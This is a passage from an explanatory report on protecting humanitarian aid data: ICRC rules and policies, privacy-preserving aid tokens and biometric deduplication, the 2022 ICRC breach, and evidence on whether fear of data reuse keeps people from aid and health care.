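The rules bind only the ICRC. It also helped produce the *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* (third edition, 2024) for other agencies, but they are not required to follow it. The handbook's editor, Massimo Marelli, heads the ICRC's Data Protection Office.

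In the general principles section of *Data Protection Principles in Humanitarian Action*, Marelli (2024) cautions that consent is valid only if people can refuse, and someone who needs food or medicine often can't. Agencies therefore usually have to rely on another basis, such as a person's vital interests or the public interest in humanitarian work. They should still explain what they are doing and let people object.

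Not relying on consent is more honest than asking a hungry family to tick a box, but it means the agency decides for the family whether the benefits justify the risks. The Rohingya refugees had at least a nominal right to refuse the sharing of their data with Myanmar.

An impact assessment is meant to make the agency's decision less arbitrary. In the handbook's method, a team describes what data it will collect, where the data will go and who will see it. It consults the people affected and others involved, lists what could go wrong, and judges how likely and serious each harm would be. It then looks for ways to reduce the risks, recommends changes and checks that managers make them. If the project changes, the team updates the assessment.

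Suppose an agency wants to record where displaced families shelter. It might find that it needs only the district to plan deliveries, and that only the local distributor needs the exact address, for a month. An army that later obtained the central register would then learn much less. The method works only if the agency considers this risk. *Data Protection as a Pillar of Humanitarian Accountability* (2026), a workshop note, recommends judging risks by harms such as violence and persecution "rather than focusing solely on corporate liability".

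The handbook's chapter on AI, written by Alessandro Mantelero, concentrates on the large datasets that AI needs and the decisions people make with the results. Both can conflict with purpose limitation. An agency that trains a model to predict which families will go hungry is using their registration data for something the families may not have expected, so it has to ask whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The chapter covers agencies' own use of AI, so it can keep an agency from building a model that an army would want, but it doesn't apply to an army that trains one itself.

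The UN's guidance on data responsibility covers more kinds of data than the ICRC's data-protection rules. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates the main UN and non-UN aid organisations, issued it in 2021 and revised it in 2023, and OCHA has its own guidelines. Both cover personal and non-personal data, including clinic coordinates and counts of displaced people, which the ICRC's rules mostly do not cover. Agencies in each country are supposed to agree on how sensitive each type of data is and how to share it, so the same list of clinics might be public in one country and secret in another. This approach addresses the danger of aggregate data much better than a rule about personal data does. But the guidance is voluntary and has no equivalent of the ICRC's commission, so an agency that publishes a dangerous map breaks no enforceable rule.

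### The policies on biometrics and AI

In August 2019, the ICRC adopted a policy that limits the use of biometrics to specific cases and requires impact assessments (ICRC, 2019). The policy starts from the principle that staff shouldn't collect data that could cause harm nobody can reduce. The ICRC had long used biometrics for a few tasks, such as identifying the dead and putting fingerprints on emergency travel documents.

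The ICRC decided against a central biometric database for aid distribution. It can instead store a recipient's fingerprint on a card that the recipient keeps. At the distribution point, a scanner compares the recipient's finger with the print on the card. The ICRC keeps no copy, so it could not give recipients' fingerprints to a government that demanded them. A recipient who no longer trusts the system can destroy the card.

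The policy allows biometrics to be shared with governments only if five conditions are all met, according to Biometric Update. One is that the person concerned gives permission. This protects people only to the extent that they are free to refuse, so the card is the stronger protection.

In 2024 the ICRC also published a policy meant to keep its own use of AI within its humanitarian mandate and principles. Its data-protection rules set a more enforceable limit. Staff may not let software alone make a decision that has legal effects for someone or seriously harms them, unless the person consents or, for some automated decisions, a contract with the person requires it. People must also be able to reach a member of staff and contest the decision. The people whom Lavender scored had no comparable protection and did not know they had a score.

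### What states have accepted

The ICRC has also asked states to restrain themselves. Every few years, the states that have joined the Geneva Conventions adopt resolutions with the ICRC and the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies at an international conference.

*Restoring Family Links while respecting privacy* (2019), a resolution of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, concerns the data used to trace missing people and reunite families. According to the conference's summary, it recognises the need to process and transfer such data "for exclusively humanitarian purposes". The resolution urges states to cooperate so that nobody requests or uses the data for purposes incompatible with the work's humanitarian nature. This is the closest that states have come to accepting purpose limitation for aid data. It would cover an intelligence officer's request for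 a list of people searching for missing fighters.

The earlier resolution does not directly cover food registers. The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024) adds that the issues in that resolution "are also important for the protection of other humanitarian data", but this statement is in the preamble, which contains no requests for action.

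The operative part of the 2024 resolution calls on states and parties to conflicts to "allow and facilitate impartial humanitarian activities", including those that rely on digital technology, and to respect and protect humanitarian staff and objects in digital operations too. It expresses concern about data breaches and about AI making malicious digital operations larger and faster, but does not mention armies putting aid records into targeting software. It acknowledges that states disagree about how IHL applies to digital operations, so it leaves open whether data is an "object".

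Neither resolution is a treaty, so their requests do not bind states, although any existing law they restate does. Varga, in *International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement*, describes even the Movement's Statutes, which an international conference adopted by consensus, as soft law. A resolution can still help a delegate who has to refuse an officer's request, because the delegate can point out that the officer's government accepted the resolution. In *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*, ICRC legal adviser Rodenhauser calls the 2024 resolution a landmark but only a first step.

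The ICRC also wants states to let data for tracing families move more freely, because relatives often end up in different countries. A progress report to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2024) argues that these transfers should stay as unrestricted as possible while meeting strict data-protection standards. The ICRC therefore wants this data to cross borders easily but stay within the Red Cross.

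In June 2026 the ICRC, the International Federation and eight national societies drafted *Principled and accountable use* (2026), a further text on how aid organisations should use digital technology. It was drafted for the Council of Delegates, which consists of the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations without the states. The draft encourages guidance on harm from "lawful or unlawful third-party access to data". Lawful access matters because a government with a valid court order can endanger people as much as a thief can. The draft also proposes joint guidance on buying technology, including on "digital independence". ICRC guidelines published by Cash Hub (2026) warn that the provider is often a commercial company, so an agency no longer controls the data after handing it over.

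### Aid cards without a central register

A promise not to misuse a register is unnecessary if the register doesn't exist. Engineers at the ICRC have worked with computer scientists on ways to hand out aid without one. Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023), in *Not Yet Another Digital ID*, designed a system that keeps each household's data on a token, which can be a smart card or a phone. It works roughly like this:

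1. **Registration.** Staff decide whether a household qualifies and how much it should get. They store this entitlement on the household's token, along with a secret number, instead of adding the family to a central list.
2. **Collection.** Someone from the household brings the token to the distribution point. The token shows what the household is entitled to and produces a tag, a string of characters that is valid for that round of aid.
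3. **Checking.** The station compares the tag with those it has already seen in the same round. If the household comes back for a second share, its token produces the same tag again and the station refuses.
4. **Audit.** The station keeps a sealed record of each entitlement. An auditor can add the sealed records together and compare the total with the food that left the warehouse, without opening any of them.

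The token computes the tag from the household's secret number *k* and the number of the round *r*:

tag = F(*k*, *r*)

F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know *k*. Within round 7, a household always gets the same tag, so it can't collect twice. In round 8 it gets a new tag that looks unrelated to the old one. Somebody who seized the station's records for both rounds could count the visits but could not tell from the tags alone which visits across the two rounds were by the same household.

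The audit uses a similar technique. If three households are entitled to 10, 15 and 25 kilograms, the auditor learns that the station should have handed out 50 kilograms in total, but not how much each household received. This lets an agency catch a station manager who reports handing out more food than he did.

Wang and colleagues proved the system's security and privacy mathematically and showed in tests that it can work at scale. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If four desks had a 40-hour week to serve 5,000 households, they would have about 115 seconds for each, so a few seconds of computation would hardly lengthen the queue. Buying cards and replacing lost ones could well cost the agency more than the computing.

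The original design handles only fixed packages of goods. *A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) extends it to a budget on a smart card, which people can spend at different shops on whatever they need. This matters because agencies increasingly give cash or vouchers, and a record of a family's purchases would show where it shops and when. Two ICRC employees worked on both projects.

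If WFP had used tokens in Gaza, the attackers of May 2026 would not have found a single file with the details of 600,000 households. But WFP registered people remotely to keep them from gathering in dangerous crowds, and handing out smart cards in person could have drawn such crowds. Phones would have avoided that problem only for families with a working phone. WFP also used families' locations to plan deliveries, so it would still have needed at least a count of families in each area.

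Tokens also can't block every way of finding out who receives aid. A soldier at a checkpoint who finds an aid card knows that its owner receives aid. An informer can watch the queue, and a registration clerk can copy names into a notebook. A household could still register twice under different names and get two valid tokens, each with its own secret number. To prevent this, the agency has to recognise people it has already registered.

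### Finding duplicates with Janus

The usual way to find duplicate registrations is to keep a central database of fingerprints or iris scans, which a security service would also want. Janus, a system that researchers from the Swiss university EPFL and the ICRC, including Marelli, published in 2023, is meant to find duplicates without a readable database.

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so software can't simply scramble each scan and look for an exact match. It has to measure how similar the scans are, and Janus does this while they stay hidden. The researchers built three versions:

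- In the first, two organisations each hold half of every record. Suppose one number in a fingerprint record is 37, and the counting starts again at zero after 999. One organisation might hold 812 and the other 225, which add up to 1,037, or 37. Either number alone reveals nothing. The two computers exchange messages that let them compare a new scan with the stored ones without putting any record back together.
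- The second version uses homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
- The third does the comparison inside a sealed part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This is much faster than the other two methods, but everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

All three versions give only one answer, whether the person is already registered. The clerk doesn't learn which record matched.

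The system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already registered, so the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of people. Registering 10,000 people takes about 50 million comparisons, and registering 100,000 takes about five billion. The researchers concluded from their tests that all three versions met the ICRC's needs for accuracy and speed. Those needs are much less demanding than a national register's, because the system only has to prevent people from registering twice for the same aid programme.

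False matches also become more common as a register grows. Suppose the software matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With 10,000 people registered, it would wrongly flag about 1 percent of honest newcomers as already on the list. With 100,000, it would flag almost 10 percent. Staff therefore need another way to check the people it flags, or families who did nothing wrong will be denied food.

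Janus has two important weaknesses as a defence against an army. Soldiers who get both halves of the records can combine them, so the two organisations holding them should be in different countries and not answer to the same government. Whoever controls a working station can also use it to look people up. A soldier could scan a traveller's finger and learn whether that person had registered for aid. Limiting the number of queries would slow a search of a whole town but would not protect one person at a checkpoint. The only complete protection is to delete the records when registration closes, but the agency could then no longer spot latecomers who register twice.

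### The 2022 breach

Neither design would have prevented the ICRC's worst data breach. On 18 January 2022, the ICRC discovered that attackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families, prisoners, and others separated from their relatives by war, disaster or migration. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the data.

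According to the ICRC, the attackers had got in on 9 November 2021, 70 days earlier. They used a known flaw in a password-management program, for which the ICRC had not installed the available patch in time. Their code was written specifically for the ICRC's servers, so the attack was targeted. The ICRC had to assume that they had copied the data. It shut down the affected systems, which interrupted the search for missing people, and appealed to the attackers not to share, sell or leak the data.

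The ICRC did not say who was responsible for the breach, and reported no sign that anyone had published or traded the data. Military use of the data is feared but has not been documented. The tailored code makes a state attacker more plausible, because a list of prisoners and the people looking for them has obvious intelligence value.

The ICRC already had its rules, its Data Protection Office and its handbook at the time, but these could not make up for a missed software update. Tokens would not have helped either, because tracing depends on comparing files from different places. A mother in one country and her son in another can find each other only if somebody can search both records. Some humanitarian work therefore needs a central database, which the agency has to protect.

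Five months after the discovery, the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations adopted a resolution on safeguarding humanitarian data. A progress report to the Council of Delegates (2024) says the resolution reaffirmed their commitment to data protection and cybersecurity. The report also warns that a breach can cause staff to lose access to people in need and can endanger both staff and those people.

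### A red cross for servers

The ICRC is working on a digital emblem, a machine-readable mark that would show that a server, device or file belongs to a medical service or a Red Cross organisation that IHL protects. Hospital servers currently have no equivalent of the red cross painted on a hospital roof to warn pilots not to bomb it. Military hackers could have their software look for the digital emblem before an operation, much as planners check a no-strike list.

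The emblem was still in development in 2026. The 2024 resolution only encouraged the ICRC to keep studying its purpose, technical feasibility and legal basis. ITU's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* (2025) dates a working session on the project to July 2025. By then, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's common standards, had set up a group to write technical standards for the emblem, according to Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*. A group of technology companies had also pledged support. States would still have to agree on what the emblem means in law, for instance by amending the annex to Additional Protocol I that regulates the existing signs. None of the draft resolutions listed in the Council of Delegates' *Documents* (2026) is about the emblem.

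Even a finished digital emblem would do little to prevent reuse. It would mark systems that armies may not attack, but IHL does not generally treat copying a file as an attack. It could also show spies which servers hold medical records. The attackers in the 2022 ICRC breach evidently knew whose servers they were on, so they would have learned nothing new from an emblem. WFP could not mark its registers with the red cross, which is reserved for medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The emblem would be most useful for preventing accidents, such as military malware spreading to a hospital it was not meant to reach.

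### Fraud and the pressure for larger databases

Donors want proof that their money feeds the people it is meant for, and the simplest proof is a large register with names and fingerprints. Their demand is reasonable, because food allocated to people who don't exist is unavailable to others, and an agency that can't detect inflated numbers may lose its funding. In 2018, after allegations that officials had exaggerated refugee numbers in Uganda, the government and UNHCR checked refugees' biometrics and found about 1.1 million people instead of the 1.4 million on record.

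One reply is that the donor needs the result of the check but not the register. An agency can use Janus to find out that somebody has registered before, and the audit in Wang and colleagues' system can show that a station handed out what it claimed. Together, the two systems could provide much of the information an auditor in Uganda wanted. However, they would have to work for more than a million people, and Janus would then need about 10,000 times as many comparisons as it does for 10,000 people.

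Fingerprint checks also detect only some kinds of fraud. They can expose invented refugees and people who register twice, but they cannot stop an official from selling flour before it reaches the distribution point, or an armed group from taxing families on their way home. An agency should therefore find out how much it loses to duplicate registrations and how much to other theft before it collects biometrics. If most of the loss happens in the warehouse, a fingerprint database adds risk for families without recovering much food.

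A donor that wants to screen recipients for links to terrorism needs names to compare with its lists, but the token system is built so that the agency doesn't have to keep any. An agency could compare encrypted lists during registration and then delete the names, but it would still have to decide whether to help a hungry person who matched. Turning that person away would conflict with impartiality, so many aid groups refuse to screen the people they help, even if they lose a grant as a result.

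## Whether reuse makes people avoid aid and health care

Aid agencies also have a practical reason to keep their records away from armies, since frightened people may stop coming for help. For that to happen, people must learn of the reuse, come to distrust whoever collected the data, and then withhold information or stay away. The process can stop at any step. People may never hear about a transfer, and a mother who does hear and is furious may still queue for food because her children are hungry.

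A fall in attendance is not enough to prove that data reuse makes people avoid aid and health care. Researchers also need to know when people heard about the reuse and what they would have done otherwise.

### Pakistan after the CIA's sham vaccination campaign

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from the children in the compound. The CIA could then compare their DNA with that of bin Laden's dead sister. The health workers Afridi hired did not know the campaign was a cover. One nurse allegedly got inside the compound, but it is still unclear whether she obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July.

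The Pakistani Taliban had long spread rumours that vaccines sterilised Muslims. In June 2012 they issued a religious edict warning that "polio agents could also be spies", and this time they cited a real case, Afridi's.

*In Vaccines We Trust?*, by the economists Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), measures changes in vaccination using a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. The paper counts a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card.

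Pakistani parents mostly decide about the polio vaccine in a child's first three months. Most parents of children born before about April 2011 had therefore decided before the news broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided afterward. The main comparison leaves out children born in between. For the measles vaccine, which children get at about nine months, it leaves out a year of births.

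Vaccination could have changed for other reasons during those months, so the study also compares districts. Its measure of sympathy for the Taliban is the share of the 2008 vote that went to a coalition of Islamist parties. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, as an invented example, that vaccination fell from 50 to 48 percent in a district with few Islamist voters and from 50 to 40 percent in one with many. The estimated effect is the extra fall of 8 percentage points. In simplified form, the equation is:

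vaccinated = β × (born after the news) × (Islamist vote share) + district effect + birth-month effect + other controls

The coefficient β measures the extra change associated with a higher Islamist vote. The district effect controls for lasting differences between places, such as geography, and the birth-month effect controls for anything that affected the whole country at once.

For each one-standard-deviation increase in Islamist support (the standard deviation measures how widely districts' votes were spread), the share of children with a first dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio. It fell by 5.4 points each for measles and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. These falls are 12 to 20 percent of the average rates. Vaccination fell 23 to 39 percent in districts near the top of the range of Islamist support, relative to those near the bottom.

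Several findings support the idea that parents were refusing vaccines. Before the news, vaccination rates had followed similar trends in more and less Islamist districts. Government records show that the number of polio vaccination drives changed similarly in both, so a lack of vaccinators does not explain the later gap. Parents in the more Islamist districts also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors. Girls' vaccination rates fell about 3 percentage points more than boys' for polio and the combined vaccine, which fits the rumour about sterilisation.

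Polio may have increased as a result. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimate that each standard-deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, roughly double the average. But this estimate rests on only four years of annual data.

The study can't show how many children in Pakistan missed a vaccine because of the CIA, since it compares districts and would miss any effect that was the same everywhere. It also can't fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Vaccination rates fell more where more people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources than from mainstream media, which suggests that propaganda caused much of the decline. The effect faded among children born after mid-2012, possibly because vaccinators had started enlisting religious leaders who supported vaccines.

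The CIA's campaign also differs from the reuse of an aid register because Afridi's team collected data for spying from the start, rather than collecting it for health care and handing it over later. Parents might react less strongly to a data-sharing agreement between two agencies, and far fewer would hear of one. The Pakistani case therefore shows that news of spying can drive people away from health care, but the effect of data transfers may not be the same size.

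Distrust persisted in some places. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* cites a survey in which 25 percent of residents in the tribal areas along the Afghan border trusted vaccinators, compared with 61 percent in areas with little conflict. The tribal areas had also seen years of war and American drone strikes, so the ruse can't explain the whole gap. For *Developing a three-dimensional narrative to counter polio vaccine refusal in Charsadda* (2020), Khan, Ashfaq and colleagues interviewed 43 people in north-western Pakistan, both parents who had refused the polio vaccine and staff of the polio programme. They found that fear of American and Jewish conspiracies was the main reason for refusal. The interviews help to explain why some parents refused, but they don't show how common refusal was.

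### What American immigrants fear

US health officials began passing Medicaid data to the immigration authorities in June 2025, while arrests of immigrants were rising sharply. Someone who stayed away from a clinic that summer might have feared that the clinic's records would reach those authorities, or that agents would be in its car park.

In autumn 2025, the health-policy research organisation KFF and the New York Times surveyed immigrant adults (KFF 2025). About half (51 percent) were somewhat or very concerned that health officials or providers would share patients' information with immigration agencies, as were 78 percent of those who were probably undocumented. *KFF's Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* points out that the survey came before the public notice of the new sharing policy. But a court had already ruled on the June transfer by the time of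 the survey, so some respondents had probably heard of it.

Many also said they had acted on their fears. The share who had gone without public help for food, housing or medical costs, for fear of exposing their own or a relative's immigration status, rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2025. Among people who were probably undocumented, it rose from 27 to 46 percent. More than half of that 46 percent could therefore reflect fear that already existed in 2023, two years before the transfer.

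In the 2025 survey, 29 percent of immigrant adults had skipped or delayed care in the past year, more often because of cost than fear. Of these, 63 percent cited cost or a lack of insurance and 19 percent cited concerns about immigration status. In response to a broader question, 14 percent of all immigrant adults surveyed said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries.

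Georgetown Law's *Immigration Enforcement’s Far-Reaching Effects on Health Outcomes* cites a survey of 691 health workers in 30 states, in which 84 percent reported moderate or substantial falls in patient visits after January 2025. Workers who had seen a fall may have been more likely to respond, and the figure does not measure how large the falls were.

### What American immigrants did

Hospital records provide more exact evidence, but they don't usually include immigration status, so researchers have to infer it. *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients* (Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues, 2026) examines visits to five Massachusetts hospitals by patients who had no recorded insurance or had a limited form of public cover open to undocumented people. On 20 January 2025, the government withdrew a policy that had limited immigration enforcement at places such as hospitals.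 In the 24 weeks after that date, adults in this group made 11.2 percent fewer emergency visits than in the 24 weeks before, and children made 13.4 percent fewer. Total visits by all patients hardly changed.

The sharing of Medicaid data can have contributed little to this drop, because the study ends on 7 July 2025, only weeks after the first transfer. The study also compares autumn and early winter with spring, so the drop may be partly seasonal, and some of the patients may have left the area.

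*Impact of Federal Anti-Immigrant Rhetoric and Policies on Emergency Department Visits* (2026), a San Francisco hospital study, avoids the seasonal problem by comparing the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2024. It reports that emergency visits by patients who were probably undocumented fell 6 percent relative to those by English speakers with a Social Security number. But the study period also ended just as the data sharing began.

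*Changes in Outpatient and Telehealth Visits Among Undocumented Patients* covers the same months at a public health system. Total outpatient visits by patients who were probably undocumented did not change meaningfully. These patients completed fewer in-person visits in some months, including 12 percent fewer in March, but used more phone and video appointments. Because a video appointment creates a medical record just as an in-person visit does, the patients who switched were probably avoiding the journey or the building rather than data collection.

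Enrolment figures from California do cover the months after the transfer. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute's *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, published in June 2026, concerns a part of the state's Medicaid programme that mainly serves undocumented adults. About 70,000 people left it, on balance, in the second half of 2025. The institute divided the decline into three parts:

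| Part of the decline | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if enrolment had followed the rest of the programme | 33,400 | 48 percent |
| Possibly due to arrests by immigration agents | 13,700 | 20 percent |
| Unexplained, and consistent with fear | 22,900 | 33 percent |

The unexplained part is about 1.6 percent of the 1.45 million people enrolled in June. It might be somewhat larger, because the institute probably overestimated how many of those arrested had been enrolled. But it could also include people who moved away or earned too much to qualify, and people put off by the governor's proposal in May to close the programme to new undocumented adults. The institute says the figures don't prove fear was the cause. The figures also can't separate fear of data sharing from fear of raids.

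Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from news reports. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported that fewer immigrants in Oregon were seeking coverage and that some with coverage had stopped going to the doctor. Parker (2026), in *Louisiana’s Reporting Law Chills Immigrant Medicaid Applications*, reports that a year after Louisiana passed its reporting law, the law was keeping immigrants and their children out of Medicaid even when they qualified. Researchers could learn more by comparing Louisiana with similar states that had raids but no such law.

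An older case comes closer to isolating the fear of being on record. In September 2018 the US government announced a plan to count the use of Medicaid and some other benefits against immigrants who applied for permanent residence. *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement* (Haro-Ramos, Axeen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 375,258 emergency visits to public hospitals in Los Angeles between 2017 and 2019. After the announcement, the share of visits without an insurer rose 2.1 percentage points more among patients who were probably undocumented than among patients born in the United States. That difference amounts to about 1,755 visits, at a typical charge of $5,670 each.

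Patients in the undocumented group still came about as often as before, averaging 4.5 visits each. Some apparently kept their names out of the public programme and accepted the bill, which visit counts alone would not show. However, these patients feared a penalty for using benefits, which is different from fearing that the hospital would tell the authorities where they lived.

Enforcement, eligibility rules and state coverage for immigrants are changing at the same time, a difficulty that *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027* describes and that all these studies face. Together, the studies indicate that fear likely keeps some immigrants away from care or coverage, but they don't show how much of that fear comes from the sharing of Medicaid data.

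### Why distrustful people still register

On 26 November 2018, Rohingya refugees in several camps in Bangladesh protested against the Smart Cards that UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government were issuing. They wanted the cards to call them Rohingya, a name that Myanmar rejects. They also urged aid groups not to give Myanmar their biometrics or copies of their documents, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps*.

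Rohingya refugee leaders called a three-day strike. The Financial Express' *Bangladesh faces refugee anger over term 'Rohingya', data collection* (2018) reports that markets closed in several camps and that Rohingya who worked for UNHCR and other aid organisations stayed at home. Some refugees held token hunger strikes and one group refused the smart cards, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Rohingyas uninterested in procuring smart cards for repatriation* (2018). Asia Times (2019) reports that the organisers ended the strike on its first day, after the government and UNHCR agreed to talks.

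The protesters went through every step, from learning about the sharing to withholding their data. But their demand about their name was at least as prominent as their demand about data, so it isn't clear how many would have gone on strike over data alone.

The refusals did not last either. UNHCR had registered only 27,000 people by the time of the protests, according to The Daily Star, yet by early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names. But refugees needed the card for food and health care. In Fortify Rights' *Refugees fear forced returns to Myanmar amidst threats, physical assault*, some also said that Bangladeshi officers had hit and threatened them to make them tell people in their camp blocks to accept the cards. The number of registrations therefore doesn't show that the Rohingya had come to trust the system.

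Enrolment can be high even when most families distrust an aid agency. Suppose 60 of 100 families distrust the agency, but only 10 of those 60 have relatives abroad who can send money for food. If those 10 stay away and everyone else registers, enrolment is 90 percent.

Distrust should therefore reduce attendance most where people can go without the service for a while. A healthy baby usually seems fine the day after missing a polio vaccine, but a family that misses a food distribution goes hungry. This may be why the CIA's ruse reduced vaccination in Pakistan while the Rohingya kept registering.

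The same reasoning applies to patients who depend on medicine. WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* describes a clinic patient who was "taking a risk because she needs her medication". Andrew Cohen, a lawyer quoted in the article, said the government probably already has the data of people enrolled in Medicaid, so staying enrolled may add no risk. People who reason like this may stay in a programme they distrust.

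People can also register but withhold information, as some Afghans did when they left their real jobs out of the national identity system. A family might leave out an adult son or stop updating its address, and the agency would still count it as enrolled. An agency could measure distrust better by offering aid cards without a central register at some randomly chosen sites and ordinary registration at others. If more people signed up for the cards, fear of the register would be a likely reason.

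### When authorities or armed groups refuse access

Civilians can also lose aid because armed groups distrust the people delivering it. Pakistani militants banned vaccination drives in some areas, and a campaign of attacks that began in July 2012 killed 70 health workers. Most of the bans and many of the attacks took place in the tribal areas, which Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's vaccination data do not cover. Their results therefore leave out the region where suspicion of spying probably did most to stop vaccinators from reaching children.

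The Taliban had campaigned against vaccines before 2011, so the CIA did not create their hostility. But in April 2013 they promised to leave polio drives alone if nobody used the drives for spying and the vaccine complied with Islamic law. The CIA had made the first condition reasonable. Earlier that year, the deans of twelve American public-health schools had protested to President Obama, and the White House later said that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. Vaccinators in Pakistan had to rely on that promise, which neither they nor parents could check.

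In Yemen, people lost food aid because of a dispute over biometrics. The World Food Programme wanted to register recipients' biometrics in areas under the Houthi authorities, who were fighting the internationally recognised government. The agency said that people were diverting food from the hungriest families and that registration would help to stop this. Arab News' *WFP blasts Houthis for hampering rollout of aid program* (2019) describes a dispute over who would control the data.

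The Houthis' stated reason was that registration bypassed the Social Welfare Fund, an agency in the Houthi-held capital, Sana'a, that coordinates with aid groups, according to Debriefer's *Yemen Houthi leaders say data control issues caused biometric dispute* (2019). On 20 June 2019, after negotiations failed, WFP announced that it was suspending food aid to 850,000 people in the city of Sana'a.

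The Houthis' stated complaint was about control, which weakens this case as evidence of suspicion about spying. Each side also had reason to distrust the other. If WFP had let the fund run the register, one party to the war would have had the biometrics of millions of people and a say in who got food. The Houthis were being asked to let a foreign agency collect data on the population they governed. They may also have wanted to protect people who profited from the diverted food. The families in Sana'a lost their food even though they had not refused anything.

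Aid groups can lose trust as well, as they did in Syria after attacks on sites whose locations they had shared.

### Whether AI makes the fear worse

None of this evidence shows that AI in particular makes people avoid aid or health care. The CIA wanted DNA from a few children in one house. The Rohingya feared what Myanmar's government would do with their names and fingerprints, regardless of whether clerks or software read them. KFF asked immigrants whether they worried about information reaching immigration agencies, but didn't ask about tools such as ELITE that put addresses on a map.

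AI could still add to people's fear. A man with no ties to any armed group has little to fear from a clerk looking for a particular suspect, but he might worry about software that scores everyone and could flag him because he lent his phone to a neighbour. He could react to this only if he knew that the software existed and that it might use his aid records, and armies seldom disclose either.

Researchers could describe the same data transfer to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that officials would search the records by hand and the other that AI would score everyone in them. If more people in the second group said they would refuse to register, AI would probably be the reason. But the Rohingya registrations suggest that what people say they would refuse can be very different from what they refuse when they need food.
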